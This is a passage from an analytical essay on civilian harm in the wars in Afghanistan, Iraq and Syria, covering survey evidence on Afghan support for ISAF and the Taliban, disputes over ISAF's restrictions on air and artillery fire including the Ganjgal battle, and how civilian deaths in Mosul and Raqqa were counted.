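In a list experiment, villagers hear a list of names and say how many they support, without saying which. Half hear three names, and the other half hear the same three plus the Taliban. Averages of 1.5 and 1.8 would imply that 30 percent support the Taliban. Unlike an endorsement experiment, this method gives an actual percentage, but a man who answers "four" reveals that he supports the Taliban.

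Lyall and his co-authors used endorsements of policy proposals to measure support. They needed proposals that both sides had really backed, and found four: prison reform, direct elections for district councils, reform of the election commission, and a stronger anti-corruption office. A villager might rate a proposal from foreign forces lower because he doubts they will carry it out, so the method may partly measure opinions other than support.

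### The survey in five Pashtun provinces

In January and early February 2011, interviewers questioned 2,754 men aged 16 and over in 204 villages. The researchers randomly chose five of the thirteen Pashtun-majority provinces (Helmand, Khost, Kunar, Logar and Uruzgan), then sampled districts, villages, households and men within them. About 89 percent of attempts produced an interview. In Uruzgan, a district manager put the last bundle of forms on a fruit truck to Kabul, and a roadside bomb wounded him the next day. The researchers left out women because they were too difficult to interview in these areas, and large towns because most Afghans lived in small settlements.

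Men who said that ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year supported ISAF less and the Taliban more than other men did. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and ISAF no more. Lyall and colleagues measured support for each group by how far its endorsement moved a man's position on reform. They expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the men's views were spread. Harm by ISAF raised support for the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations more than harm by the Taliban raised support for ISAF. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.81, so the difference is probably real but could be very small.

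The researchers attribute it to intergroup bias. People tend to blame circumstances for harm by their own group and to treat harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character. Most of the Taliban and most of the men surveyed were Pashtuns. Among Pashtuns, harm by ISAF did not change support for the Taliban in tribes that had sided with them, where support was already high, but raised it in other tribes. The gap between the two groups of tribes was 0.61 standard deviations. If these figures reflect cause and effect, ISAF lost most among the people it still had some chance of winning over.

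About 37 percent of the men said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 percent said the same of the Taliban. These shares are surprisingly high given that the UN attributed only 440 civilian deaths in the whole country to international and Afghan government forces in 2010, and over 2,000 to insurgents. But the survey's definition of harm included property damage, which was far more common than death and which ISAF did not record systematically. Some villagers may also have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs, reasoning that nobody would have planted them if the foreigners had stayed away.

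Most of the harm in the survey is therefore not the kind that the limits on air strikes were meant to prevent. Those limits had been in force for some time by 2010, but a family could still answer yes if ISAF had broken its door or orchard wall. These answers fit McChrystal's reason for limiting night raids, which was to reduce resentment rather than casualties.

### Whether the harm changed their minds

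The researchers randomised the endorsements but not the harm. In *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, a brief for a network of political scientists, Hanson notes that a man who already favoured the Taliban might be more likely to blame ISAF when a firefight wrecked his house, and that ISAF and the Taliban may have harmed different kinds of people. Hanson concludes that the researchers provide substantial evidence against both explanations, though the survey cannot rule them out.

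Lyall and colleagues also compared the men's attitudes with military records of attacks near each village, using several distances and periods, and with records of civilian casualties in 2010. None of these comparisons showed a consistent relationship. The researchers think the men's own reports of harm are the better measure, since the records omitted property damage and could not identify individual victims. That is reasonable, given how badly ISAF kept its casualty data. But attitudes would also track reported harm and not recorded violence if loyalty shaped whom the men blamed.

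Bias in whom the men blamed could also explain the difference between the tribes. In a tribe where nearly everyone favours the Taliban, loyalty varies too little to affect the answers much, so the bias would show up mainly in the other tribes. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to question the same men before and after an incident, but they questioned these men only once.

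The men also rated how often each side took precautions to avoid hurting civilians, from 0 for never to 3 for always. ISAF averaged 0.56 and the Taliban 1.92. I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, because the men were asked directly about both sides, often in front of other people in areas that the Taliban controlled, which may have discouraged candid answers. The researchers had designed their other questions to avoid this problem. If the ratings do reflect what the men believed, a year and a half of McChrystal's and Petraeus's directives had made little impression on these villages.

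### Payments after harm

The researchers also asked men who said ISAF had harmed them whether foreign forces had "approached" them afterwards. They chose this word because villagers understood it to mean compensation, and asking about money directly was too sensitive. ISAF typically paid about $2,500. The Taliban might praise the dead in a funeral speech, then provide small monthly payments or supplies such as kerosene.

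Among men whom ISAF had harmed, support for the Taliban relative to ISAF was 0.91 standard deviations lower in those ISAF approached than in those it did not (confidence interval 0.46 to 1.40). This difference was large enough to offset nearly all of the harm's apparent effect. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) later summarised the evidence more cautiously in *Afghan civilians are much more tolerant of harm from the Taliban*, calling it "suggestive" and writing that assistance reversed much, but not all, of the loss of support.

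This result warrants caution because ISAF had approached only 16 percent of the men who said it had harmed them, or about 160 men going by the survey's percentages. The Taliban had approached over 60 percent of the men who reported harm from them. ISAF units were less likely to return to villages where they expected armed resistance, and people with small claims often had to travel to a military base to collect their money. The men who received payments may therefore have been friendlier to ISAF before they were paid. Ethics rules also prevented the researchers from recording what kind of harm each man had suffered, in case the details identified him, so we can't tell whether a payment works as well after a child's death as after damage to a wall.

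General aid had a much weaker link to support in the same survey. Neither US commanders' quick local projects nor the large national programme of village grants was clearly related to it, although the sample of 21 districts was too small to detect modest effects. A later, more informative randomised trial, reported in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020), tested vocational training and cash transfers among 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Training modestly improved their livelihoods but had little effect on which side they supported. Cash did not raise incomes and increased support only temporarily.

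The trial tested aid to young people in general, so compensation could still work by acknowledging a particular wrong. But the trial found little effect from training when researchers, rather than troops, decided who received it, which makes the selection problem harder to dismiss. A fair test of compensation would be to promptly pay a random half of a group of families with valid claims, then measure support before paying the others.

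### Support, attacks and tips

The asymmetry in the survey matches the Afghan study of attacks, in which Condra and colleagues found that only casualties caused by ISAF had a significant effect. Intergroup bias could also explain why Sunni areas were the exception in Iraq, since people there were most likely to see the insurgents as their own side.

Both studies also suggest that the effect is mostly local. Lyall and colleagues found a weaker effect when a man had only heard of harm by ISAF in his area, though their evidence is thin. The estimated difference in support for ISAF was about 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Lyall and colleagues doubt that the Pashtun code of revenge can explain their results, because it should turn people against the Taliban just as much when the Taliban harm them. The code could still matter if people apply it more readily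 to foreigners.

Hirose, Imai and Lyall (2017), in *Can Civilian Attitudes Predict Insurgent Violence?*, used a survey experiment in 204 Afghan villages and found that villages with more favourable attitudes towards ISAF had more insurgent violence. They argue that insurgents treat such attitudes as a cue when choosing targets and tactics. If so, winning a village's support could make the village more dangerous, at least for a time, and a headquarters that judged public opinion by the number of attacks would sometimes mistake support for hostility.

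This is consistent with the findings of Condra and colleagues, who studied what happened in a district after ISAF harmed civilians. Insurgents may attack more often both in villages friendly to ISAF and in places where ISAF has just given people a reason to fight. So a rise in attacks is, by itself, poor evidence that civilians have turned against the troops.

Tips come closer to showing what civilians did. In newly declassified records from Iraq, Shaver and Shapiro found that tips fell after government forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. The changes were apparently small. A 2017 Foreign Affairs article on the research, *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, describes one of them as "approximately one additional tip". One tip can still matter a great deal if it gives the location of a bomb, but in a simple count it is worth no more than a false accusation against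 a neighbour.

Harm by insurgents also seems to have led civilians in Afghanistan to give intelligence to security forces. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found this effect in declassified military records. Their finding is compatible with the survey, in which harm by the Taliban won ISAF no support. A man can report the insurgent who killed his brother without coming to like foreign troops, particularly if he can go to the Afghan police. A few callers are also enough to change the number of tips. If ten more people phone in from a district of 83,000, average opinion there has hardly changed.

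A commander therefore needs to measure civilian support separately from the information civilians provide. If ISAF had looked only at surveys in 2011, it might have concluded that Taliban abuses never helped it, and tips alone might have led it to mistake anger at the Taliban for approval of ISAF.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The main evidence against the generals' view comes from Pakistan. Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, used a survey of residents of North Waziristan, the part of the country that US drones struck most, along with interviews and other sources. He concluded that the strikes had little effect on militant recruitment in Pakistan or elsewhere. Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, a review for an academic forum, called the article a welcome change in a debate that often produced more argument than understanding.

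Shah had earlier reported on 147 interviews with adults from the area. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *Coming Drone Blowback*, which criticizes him, 79 percent supported the strikes, and most believed they rarely killed non-combatants. Experts Shah cited said most locals preferred drones to the Pakistani military's offensives, which did more damage. In a published reply, Tahir and Ahmad rejected the assumptions behind his argument.

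The interviews are better evidence of what these people said about drones than of how many others joined the militants. If the strikes had doubled the share of adults who joined, from two in a thousand to four, a random sample of 147 people would probably contain no recruits either before or after the increase, because the expected number would rise only from 0.3 to 0.6. People who had joined would also be hard to interview, and asking directly about drones and militants presents the same difficulty as asking about the Taliban in Helmand.

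Shah's conclusion may still be right for Waziristan even if it is wrong for Afghanistan. His respondents compared drones with an army offensive that could destroy a whole village, whereas Afghans in the survey were judging harm by foreign troops who also patrolled their fields and searched their houses. Men who had more frequent contact with those troops supported ISAF less, although this may be because ISAF patrolled most where it was already unpopular. If people in Waziristan thought drones mostly hit militants, they also had less reason to blame the Americans for the strikes. Intergroup bias would also be weaker where residents saw the militants as outsiders.

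*The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, a statistical study covering 2007 to 2011, measures terrorist activity, so it does not depend on people answering survey questions honestly. Its results lend some support to the view that drone strikes helped US counterterrorism but do not suggest long-term effects. The available data could not show whether recruitment increased.

Recruitment was also only one part of the generals' argument. ISAF's patrols depended on villagers' warnings, and the United States had no such patrols in Waziristan, so civilian anger that would have done little harm to the drone campaign could badly hurt ISAF.

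## Soldiers' objections to the restrictions

ISAF's patrols needed artillery and aircraft as well as warnings from villagers, and many soldiers thought their commanders were giving up too much firepower to win Afghans over. Objections began within days of General McChrystal's July 2009 directive. An opinion piece in The Washington Times that month reported that military bloggers were calling the new limits "nutty" and even "suicidal". It also quoted Captain Michael Waldrop, a former ground commander in Afghanistan, who wrote that many more of his men would have died without air support and that enemies had gone free because higher commands had no idea what was happening on the battlefield. He wrote this a week after McChrystal signed the order, so he was describing fights under earlier rules. His account is good evidence that air support saves soldiers, but not of the new order's effects.

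Later complaints were about particular requests that superiors refused. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, collected several. Felter had led the ISAF advisory team that promoted restraint, so he had little reason to exaggerate them. In one case, US Army Rangers came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one was seriously wounded. The platoon's grenades, machine guns and recoilless rifle couldn't get through the thick walls. The Rangers asked for a Hellfire missile from an Apache helicopter, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The officer who described the incident said such missions were the hardest to explain to the men.

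McChrystal probably intended this kind of refusal, because the platoon had a way out and took it. A British sergeant or warrant officer in Sangin, in Helmand, agreed that ISAF had killed too many civilians, but complained that insurgents were shooting at his men and "we are not allowed to shoot back". He was wrong about ISAF's directive, which preserved self-defence, but he may have been right about the orders that reached his unit, since lower headquarters and national governments could add their own limits.

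Felter and Shapiro concede that the restrictions protected the Taliban as well as civilians. A gunman who fires from a house with civilians inside and escapes when the patrol withdraws can do the same the next day. Some Afghan soldiers, who depended on American firepower, also objected when ISAF units withheld it.

Fear of an inquiry made some units more cautious. A Ranger commander who deployed in 2010 said his men complied partly because they didn't want to get their whole task force shut down. He said that once they left the scene of a raid, anyone could claim anything, and President Karzai's office typically backed the claim after an inquiry. Felter and Shapiro describe a 2010 raid in Ghazni province in which Rangers' bullets passed through a gunman and hit a woman behind him. The Rangers' inquiry supported this account, while the Afghan inquiry concluded that no Taliban had been there.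 Felter and Shapiro side with the Rangers, but the unit was investigating itself, and the first American inquiry into Azizabad in 2008 had been badly wrong.

### Ganjgal, 8 September 2009

The most serious accusation against the directive arose from a battle in Kunar province. On 3 September 2009 insurgents fired on a patrol near the village of Dam Darah. According to *The Afghan Surge* (Mortimer, 2023), an official US Army history, elders from neighbouring Ganjgal renounced the attack and asked coalition forces to come and help rebuild their mosque. On 8 September about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police set out for Ganjgal with some fifteen American advisers. A one-day delay had left the operation without dedicated aircraft, but its leaders went ahead because they expected artillery to make up for this.

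The insurgents knew they were coming and opened fire from the village and the high ground around it. The advisers radioed for artillery and for smoke shells to hide their retreat. Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter who was with them, reported that the first shots came at 5.30 a.m. and the first request for support at 5.50, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kunar Attack Raises Questions About Rules of Engagement*. Long War Journal's *4 Marines, 9 Afghan troops killed in Kunar ambush* (2009) quotes his report that commanders refused artillery, "citing new rules to avoid civilian casualties". The troops had repeatedly told the commanders that the targets weren't near the village.

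McClatchy later obtained a summary of the official investigation, and Truthout reprinted McClatchy's report as *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*. The artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and the operations centre authorised no more from 6.39 a.m. until 4.15 p.m. Mortimer writes that helicopters arrived after about ninety minutes.

First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, Gunnery Sergeant Edwin Johnson and Staff Sergeant Aaron Kenefick of the Marines died in the fight, as did James Layton of the Navy, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter. Army Sergeant Kenneth Westbrook was wounded and died in October. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) gives the same total of fourteen dead, although other official accounts give thirteen or fifteen.

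Captain William Swenson, who was advising the border police, blamed the directive almost immediately. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013) summarises his statements of 13 and 16 September 2009. He said that the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult fire missions and that the authority to approve fire was "at an echelon above reality". The battalion's operations centre had refused his requests because civilians and their buildings were too close. Another officer had to call for smoke seven times before he received it, and most of the casualties came as the men pulled back without it.

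The Army and Marine colonels who investigated blamed the officers, and found that the directive had not caused the lack of artillery support. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. The two majors who were the senior officers present came and went, leaving a captain from the night shift in charge for more than four hours of the fighting. The majors also decided against sending a relief force. A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer wouldn't divert it because the request had bypassed his brigade headquarters and the gunship was assigned to another operation. The colonels called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" but devastating. They thought the three Marines and Layton had probably died during the wait for air support. Three officers received reprimands.

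The colonels' finding and Swenson's complaint can both be right, because Swenson was complaining of reluctance, and a directive can make officers reluctant to fire without forbidding them to. One of the majors told the investigators he had refused artillery because he didn't know where the friendly troops were, the village was close, communications were garbled, and some requests were inaccurate or incomplete. Concern for the village was therefore one of his reasons, but the directive didn't require him to refuse. It restricted fire on homes, and the troops wanted to hit attackers on the slopes. It also allowed commanders to protect their troops when nothing else would work, and these men couldn't break contact without smoke.

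According to Swenson, the battalion "started using fires more liberally" after the battle, and rocket attacks on its base declined. McChrystal hadn't replaced his directive, so the battalion had probably been free to do this all along. This supports both the colonels' view that the directive's wording wasn't the obstacle and Swenson's view that the officers had applied it too timidly.

*Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) suggests that the officers may have worried more about hitting their own side than about harming villagers. It describes a 2008 fight in Iraq in which soldiers requested an air strike on a mosque from which they were taking fire. Josh McLaughlin, a fire support officer, repeatedly checked the location with them before a jet began its bombing run. Commanders aborted the strike, and McLaughlin then watched the soldiers clear a different mosque, one too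 new to appear on his imagery. Swenson wanted headquarters to fire any mission that a ground commander requested, without question. That policy would have destroyed the wrong mosque in Iraq, though it might have saved lives at Ganjgal.

The finding that cleared the directive deserves some caution because the colonels were investigating for Major General Curtis Scaparrotti, who served under McChrystal. Scaparrotti's command could reprimand three officers more easily than it could fault McChrystal's central policy. The Inspector General later examined only how Swenson's Medal of Honor recommendation had gone missing, not the battle. Swenson said he had been told that his comments had made him "powerful enemies", and he suspected that someone had destroyed the recommendation. The Inspector General found no evidence that a senior official had done so, and noted testimony that the awards section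 frequently lost paperwork. Swenson eventually received the medal. Even if his suspicion was unfounded, officers who shared it would have had a reason to keep quiet about their objections.

### Courageous restraint

ISAF called what it was asking of its soldiers "courageous restraint". Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, wanted to recognise it with a medal. The ISAF advisory team argued that the force already rewarded valour in combat, but that in a counterinsurgency holding fire was sometimes the most effective choice.

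Felter and Shapiro's best example comes from Garmsir district in Helmand, in January 2010. A crowd angered by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at a line of US Marines. Several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules of engagement would have allowed them to fire, but none did. In the following months their battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding homemade bombs, largely because of tips from local people. This is only one battalion, though, and it may have been on good terms with residents before the riot.

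The medal never gained much support within ISAF. The army had trained and rewarded soldiers for aggression, and many disliked the idea of honouring restraint. The medal would also have been hard to award fairly. Everyone in Garmsir could see that the Marines had been right to hold fire, but a soldier who decides not to shoot a man digging beside a road at night may never find out whether the man was a farmer.

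In June 2010 Rolling Stone published Michael Hastings's article "The Runaway General". McChrystal lost his command over his staff's disparaging remarks about the administration in the article. According to Mortimer, Hastings had meant to draw attention to the gap between leaders and soldiers over counterinsurgency. Hastings described a platoon near Kandahar that had a laminated card with instructions to patrol only where they were reasonably certain they wouldn't have to defend themselves with lethal force. Nothing in the published directive resembles this instruction, and Hastings wrote that the rules had become distorted as they passed down the chain of command.

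By then some of the complaints had reached members of Congress. After promising the Senate a review, Petraeus stopped lower headquarters from adding restrictions but kept ISAF's main limit on strikes. He told an interviewer that he never wanted soldiers to feel that their commander wouldn't come to their rescue. But in his August 2010 foreword to the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, he praised McChrystal's efforts to reduce civilian harm. He had also asked the study team to return and assess his own efforts.

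### Whether restraint cost soldiers' lives

Coalition deaths rose from about 295 in 2008 to 520 in 2009 and 710 in 2010, according to iCasualties, an independent website that tracked them. We would expect this pattern if the restrictions were getting soldiers killed, but there are other explanations for it.

The insurgency was growing before McChrystal arrived. According to the NATO figures that Felter and Shapiro cite, attacks in the first five months of 2009 were 21 to 78 percent higher than a year earlier, depending on the region. In December 2009 President Obama sent another 30,000 troops, which brought the American total to about 98,000. A larger force will usually suffer more deaths even if each soldier faces no more risk. Commanders also sent many of the new troops to the most dangerous places. The number of Marines in the south rose from 12,000 to about 20,000 before the February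 2010 assault on Marjah, a Taliban stronghold.

Troops also died because they lacked nearby aircraft and sound defences. On 3 October 2009 about 300 insurgents attacked Combat Outpost Keating in the eastern mountains, leaving nine coalition dead by Mortimer's count. The nearest air support was a forty-minute flight away, and the Army's investigators blamed leaders who had left known weaknesses in the outpost's defences. Roadside bombs killed many other soldiers. Limits on bombing houses do not directly expose soldiers to these bombs, although they could let the man who plants one survive an earlier firefight.

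Felter and Shapiro's data cover the risk to civilians, not to troops. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident before McChrystal's directive and about 0.02 afterwards. Felter and Shapiro credit the new emphasis from senior commanders, but they date the start of the fall to late May 2009, when General McKiernan was still in command. Their figures are four-week averages, so some of the fall may come from the deaths at Granai on 4 May dropping out of the average.

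They also suggest that restraint probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths, because it left more Taliban alive to kill people. Their graph provides little support for this. Insurgents caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per combat incident throughout the period, with no clear rise after the directive. But if restraint led to more combat incidents, a rate per incident would not show the extra deaths.

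The military's own studies don't settle the question either. In April 2010 ISAF's advisory team found that attacks on coalition forces stayed higher for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. McChrystal later said the briefing had really affected him. If the finding is right, restraint prevented some attacks, but the team did not compare this benefit with the harm to soldiers from refused air support. Lewis and his co-authors saw no apparent harm to the mission, but a mission can succeed even if more soldiers die.

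Shapiro estimated that in Helmand, one American casualty was prevented for every ten incidents of civilian harm avoided. As a rough illustration, if one in five of the strikes that commanders refuse would have hurt civilians, they would have to refuse fifty strikes to avoid ten incidents and prevent one American casualty. If those fifty refusals led to two extra American casualties, the troops would be worse off overall. Nobody has published how many soldiers were killed or wounded because a strike was refused.

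ISAF might have been able to estimate how the restrictions affected its losses. Until August 2010 some brigades and battalions had stricter rules than others, so analysts could have compared their losses. They would have had to allow for the chance that the stricter commanders had more populated districts or weaker enemies. Records of refused requests would have helped even more, if units had kept them.

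Restraint very probably led to some soldiers' deaths, because a refused strike sometimes leaves an enemy gun firing. But the evidence doesn't show whether it raised or lowered ISAF's total losses. The danger was also uneven. The commentary *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) noted that small adviser teams like the one at Ganjgal had no artillery or aircraft of their own. They therefore depended more than other units on someone else's decision to fire. If restraint did reduce later attacks, the benefit went to whoever was patrolling the district months later.

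### Veterans who want looser rules

McChrystal told Felter that the soldiers who understood his policy had spent a long time in one area and had enough contact with its people to see how complex the situation was. Kolenda's experience with the elders in his valley fits this explanation, but Swenson's doesn't. Swenson worked alongside Afghan border police, respected them, and said Afghan forces had given him faster fire support than his own battalion. He still wanted headquarters to approve fire more readily.

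One US infantry officer recalled that his men found the first directives limiting force the hardest to accept because they were used to "total freedom of maneuver" in Iraq and in the early years in Afghanistan. They later adjusted. Other soldiers wanted clearer rules, not necessarily looser ones. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The Lincoln Daily News reported that a member of the special forces told investigators his unit had asked how far to go and been asked the same question in return.

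Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary since January 2025, led an infantry platoon in Iraq and later taught counterinsurgency in Kabul, but he drew the opposite lesson from McChrystal's. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he recalls a military lawyer in Iraq telling his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless the man pointed it at them with intent to fire. Hegseth writes that he told his men to ignore this advice. In September 2025 he told an audience of generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

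If Hegseth remembers the briefing correctly, he had a reasonable complaint. The law of war doesn't require soldiers to wait for an enemy fighter to take aim, and carrying a rocket launcher is far better evidence that a man is a fighter than carrying a shovel. But the story is about a lawyer's advice in Iraq, years before McChrystal's directive, so it doesn't show that limits on bombing Afghan homes were a mistake. Hegseth also wrote it nearly two decades after the briefing, in a book arguing for a change in policy. Kolenda's account of how he learned restraint has a similar weakness.

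According to War on the Rocks, critics of civilian protection policies, including some inside the military, have also extended the argument beyond counterinsurgency. They say that in a large war, limits stricter than the law will make troops hesitate, and lives will be lost as a result. Their case is stronger where an army doesn't depend on local people for information, but they still need evidence that the limits cause those losses.

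Field experience alone can't explain why ISAF tightened its rules, because it also led soldiers to demand looser ones. Swenson had seen men die while they waited for artillery, and Kolenda had listened to elders describe their dead relatives. Each had learned something true about the war, but neither could tell from his own valley how many deaths a rule would prevent or cause across the country. The outcome depended on which experiences the people in charge took seriously and what else they knew. Petraeus heard the soldiers' complaints and kept the main limit, while Hegseth has cut back the Pentagon's work on civilian harm.

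## What happened to the lessons in Mosul and Raqqa

Petraeus kept McChrystal's main limit in 2010, but he had taken over the same force in the same war. That force, ISAF, ended its mission at the end of 2014. By then Islamic State (IS), a jihadist group, held Mosul, Iraq's second city, and had made Raqqa in Syria its capital. A US-led coalition began bombing IS in 2014 and helped local forces retake Mosul (October 2016 to July 2017) and Raqqa (June to October 2017). Thousands of civilians died in the two battles.

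Lewis, who helped write the 2010 study of civilian casualties, later compared this campaign with ISAF's. In his chapter for Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues, he writes that officers' experience in Afghanistan influenced their tactics. International forces' share of Afghan civilian deaths had fallen from 39 percent in 2008 to 9 percent in 2012, according to the US Institute of Peace (USIP). But in 2016 Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* was already warning that the military could quickly lose the Afghan lessons without steady attention from its leaders.

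### From patrols to sieges

In Afghanistan, ISAF's own soldiers or advisers usually requested the air strikes. In Iraq and Syria, local allies did most of the ground fighting. Iraqi soldiers and police attacked Mosul, and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance, attacked Raqqa. The United States also capped the number of its troops in Syria, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), so few Americans saw the streets their aircraft were bombing.

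RAND, a research organisation, studied the battle for Raqqa at the Pentagon's request. It interviewed more than 80 people and reviewed thousands of pages of strike logs and reports. RAND's essay on the study, which the activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted as *Civilian Casualties*, describes how SDF fighters called for strikes when snipers had them pinned down. American planners often had only minutes to look for civilians. The SDF was short of fighters and often preferred to bring down a whole building rather than lose more of them searching it for one sniper. Most strikes were "dynamic", meaning they weren't planned well in advance, which left little time for the careful estimates of collateral damage that precede a planned strike.

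The Afghan rules also relied on troops being able to withdraw, which was barely an option in Mosul and Raqqa. McChrystal's patrols had to consider withdrawing before they asked for a bomb on a house, and they often could, because ISAF rarely needed that particular house. In Raqqa the goal was to annihilate the IS fighters in the city, so a platoon that backed away from a sniper would have to face him again the next day.

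The coalition made strikes easier to approve in December 2016, when the advance into Mosul had slowed. It let more of its officers near the front approve them without going through a command centre in Baghdad, the Associated Press reported early the next year. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition, had led troops in eastern Afghanistan, so inexperience in that war doesn't explain the change. Donald Trump's promises to fight IS harder can't explain it either, because he took office a month later.

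Delegating was defensible, because Iraqi soldiers were dying while they waited for aircraft, and an adviser near the front may know more about a street than an officer in Baghdad. But delegating also removed a second check on each request. Its effect on civilian deaths is hard to isolate. In February 2017 the assault moved from eastern Mosul to the west, where the old city's streets were narrower and more crowded, so deaths would probably have risen under the old procedure too.

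### Two snipers in Mosul al-Jadida

On 17 March 2017, Iraqi counterterrorism troops in western Mosul's al-Jadida district came under fire from two IS snipers in the upper part of a building. The troops asked for a strike, and an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb. The building collapsed on families sheltering on the lower floors. US Central Command's investigation, published that May, found that at least 101 civilians had died inside and four next door. Investigators could not account for another 36 people reportedly there.

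The investigators concluded that the bomb was too small to have brought down the building by itself and that it had set off explosives IS had placed inside. They said that neither the Iraqis nor the coalition had known about the explosives or the families, and that bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the area for the previous two days. Some residents and rescue workers disputed that IS had stored explosives there.

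Even on the official account, this was close to the situation ISAF had written its rules for, in which gunmen were in a house and nobody was sure who else was inside. Petraeus's 2010 directive did not apply in Iraq, and its classified exceptions for risk to troops might have allowed the strike anyway. But it would have required someone to ask who else was in the house before the strike.

The coalition had also already seen stored explosives kill civilians. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an IS car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians, as Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues recount. The comparison is imperfect because everyone involved in the Hawija strike knew the target contained explosives.

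### How each count was made

The Associated Press reported in December 2017 that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians had died in the battle for Mosul. Its reporters combined a list of names from the city's morgue with databases kept by monitoring groups. They attributed at least 3,200 of the deaths to air strikes, artillery or mortars fired by the coalition or Iraqi forces. The coalition had acknowledged 326 deaths, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the higher one includes people killed by Iraqi fire.

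Amnesty International's researchers spent two weeks in Raqqa in February 2018, visiting 42 strike sites and interviewing 112 witnesses and survivors (*War of annihilation*, 2018). The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reported the result of Amnesty's later work with Airwars, a London group that monitors reports of civilian harm. The two groups had collected 1,000 names and verified 641 of the deaths on the ground, so the figure of 1,600 also relies on reports that nobody had checked at the scene.

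The coalition's count of civilian deaths in Raqqa started far below outside counts and grew slowly. When the city fell in October 2017, the coalition had conceded five likely deaths there, for the period up to mid-July, according to Airwars. By then, the Syrian Network for Human Rights attributed 1,058 deaths to the coalition. By 2022 the Pentagon had accepted 178, and outside groups had identified 744.

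For *The Uncounted*, published by The New York Times Magazine in November 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to find every air strike in three areas in and around Mosul, and visited the sites to ask what had happened. They didn't start from a list of known deaths because such a list can't show how often strikes kill nobody. Of the 103 coalition strikes in their sample, about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied one in 157, and at that rate a sample of this size would include fewer than one such strike on average.

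Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the choice of places might explain some of it. The official rate covered all of Iraq, including strikes on fighters in open desert, while the three areas were towns and a city neighbourhood. Still, the official rate would have to be about thirty times higher in such places than across Iraq as a whole to match what Khan and Gopal found.

They also told the story of Basim Razzo, who lived in Mosul under IS. In September 2015, more than a year before the battle for the city, coalition aircraft bombed his house and his brother's next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Planners had watched the houses from the air and had time to check, so neither a trapped platoon nor a siege explains the mistake.

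In December 2021 The New York Times published military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war, which Khan had sued to obtain. The files cover late 2014 to early 2018 and record what officers knew before and after each strike. None contains a finding of wrongdoing. The files list mistaken identity as a cause in about 4 percent of the cases. Khan also visited many of the sites, where she found it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Her visits weren't a random sample of the files, but an analyst who had only the files would have thought misidentification a minor problem.

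### Why the official numbers were lower

The military counted a death only if it judged the report of it credible, meaning that US forces had more likely than not caused the harm. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's 2018 Civilian Casualties Report*, it could reject a report because it had no record of a US strike near that place and time, its video and other intelligence suggested that nobody had been hurt, or the report contained too little information.

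Officers who apply that rule perfectly will still undercount deaths. Suppose the coalition receives ten reports, each describing one death, and correctly judges that each has a 40 percent chance of being true. About four people have probably died, but every report fails the test, so the official count is zero. The rule makes sense for deciding whether to admit responsibility for a particular strike, but adding up the cases that pass it is a poor way to estimate total deaths.

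Officials in Raqqa also demanded more evidence than the rule required. RAND found they wanted a "smoking gun" before they would investigate. In the weeks before the battle, US aircraft bombed a former school where the coalition believed IS was hiding fighters and weapons. Officials looked at surveillance images, saw no clear sign of civilians under the rubble and dismissed reports of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch sent people to the site, learned from survivors that displaced families had been living there, and listed 40 of the dead by name. According to RAND's essay, its researchers saw this pattern dozens of times. Aerial video had missed the dead in Afghanistan for the same reason, but ISAF patrols there could sometimes check on the ground. In an Amnesty video quoted by The Intercept, Donatella Rovera, who led Amnesty's work in Raqqa, said she was doing "the work that the coalition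 should be doing".

Lewis said at a 2021 event, published as CSIS's *Improving Civilian Protection in Conflict*, that 58 percent of the civilian harm the US eventually acknowledged in Iraq and Syria had first come to light through someone outside the military.

It is much more likely that the coalition missed most of the civilians it killed in Raqqa than that its official figure of 178 is right. For that figure to be right, Amnesty and Airwars would have to be wrong about more than 70 percent of the 641 deaths they verified on the ground. Outside counts can be too high, because investigators may record a dead fighter in ordinary clothes as a civilian, and relatives may blame an aircraft for an SDF shell.

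### What the reviews found

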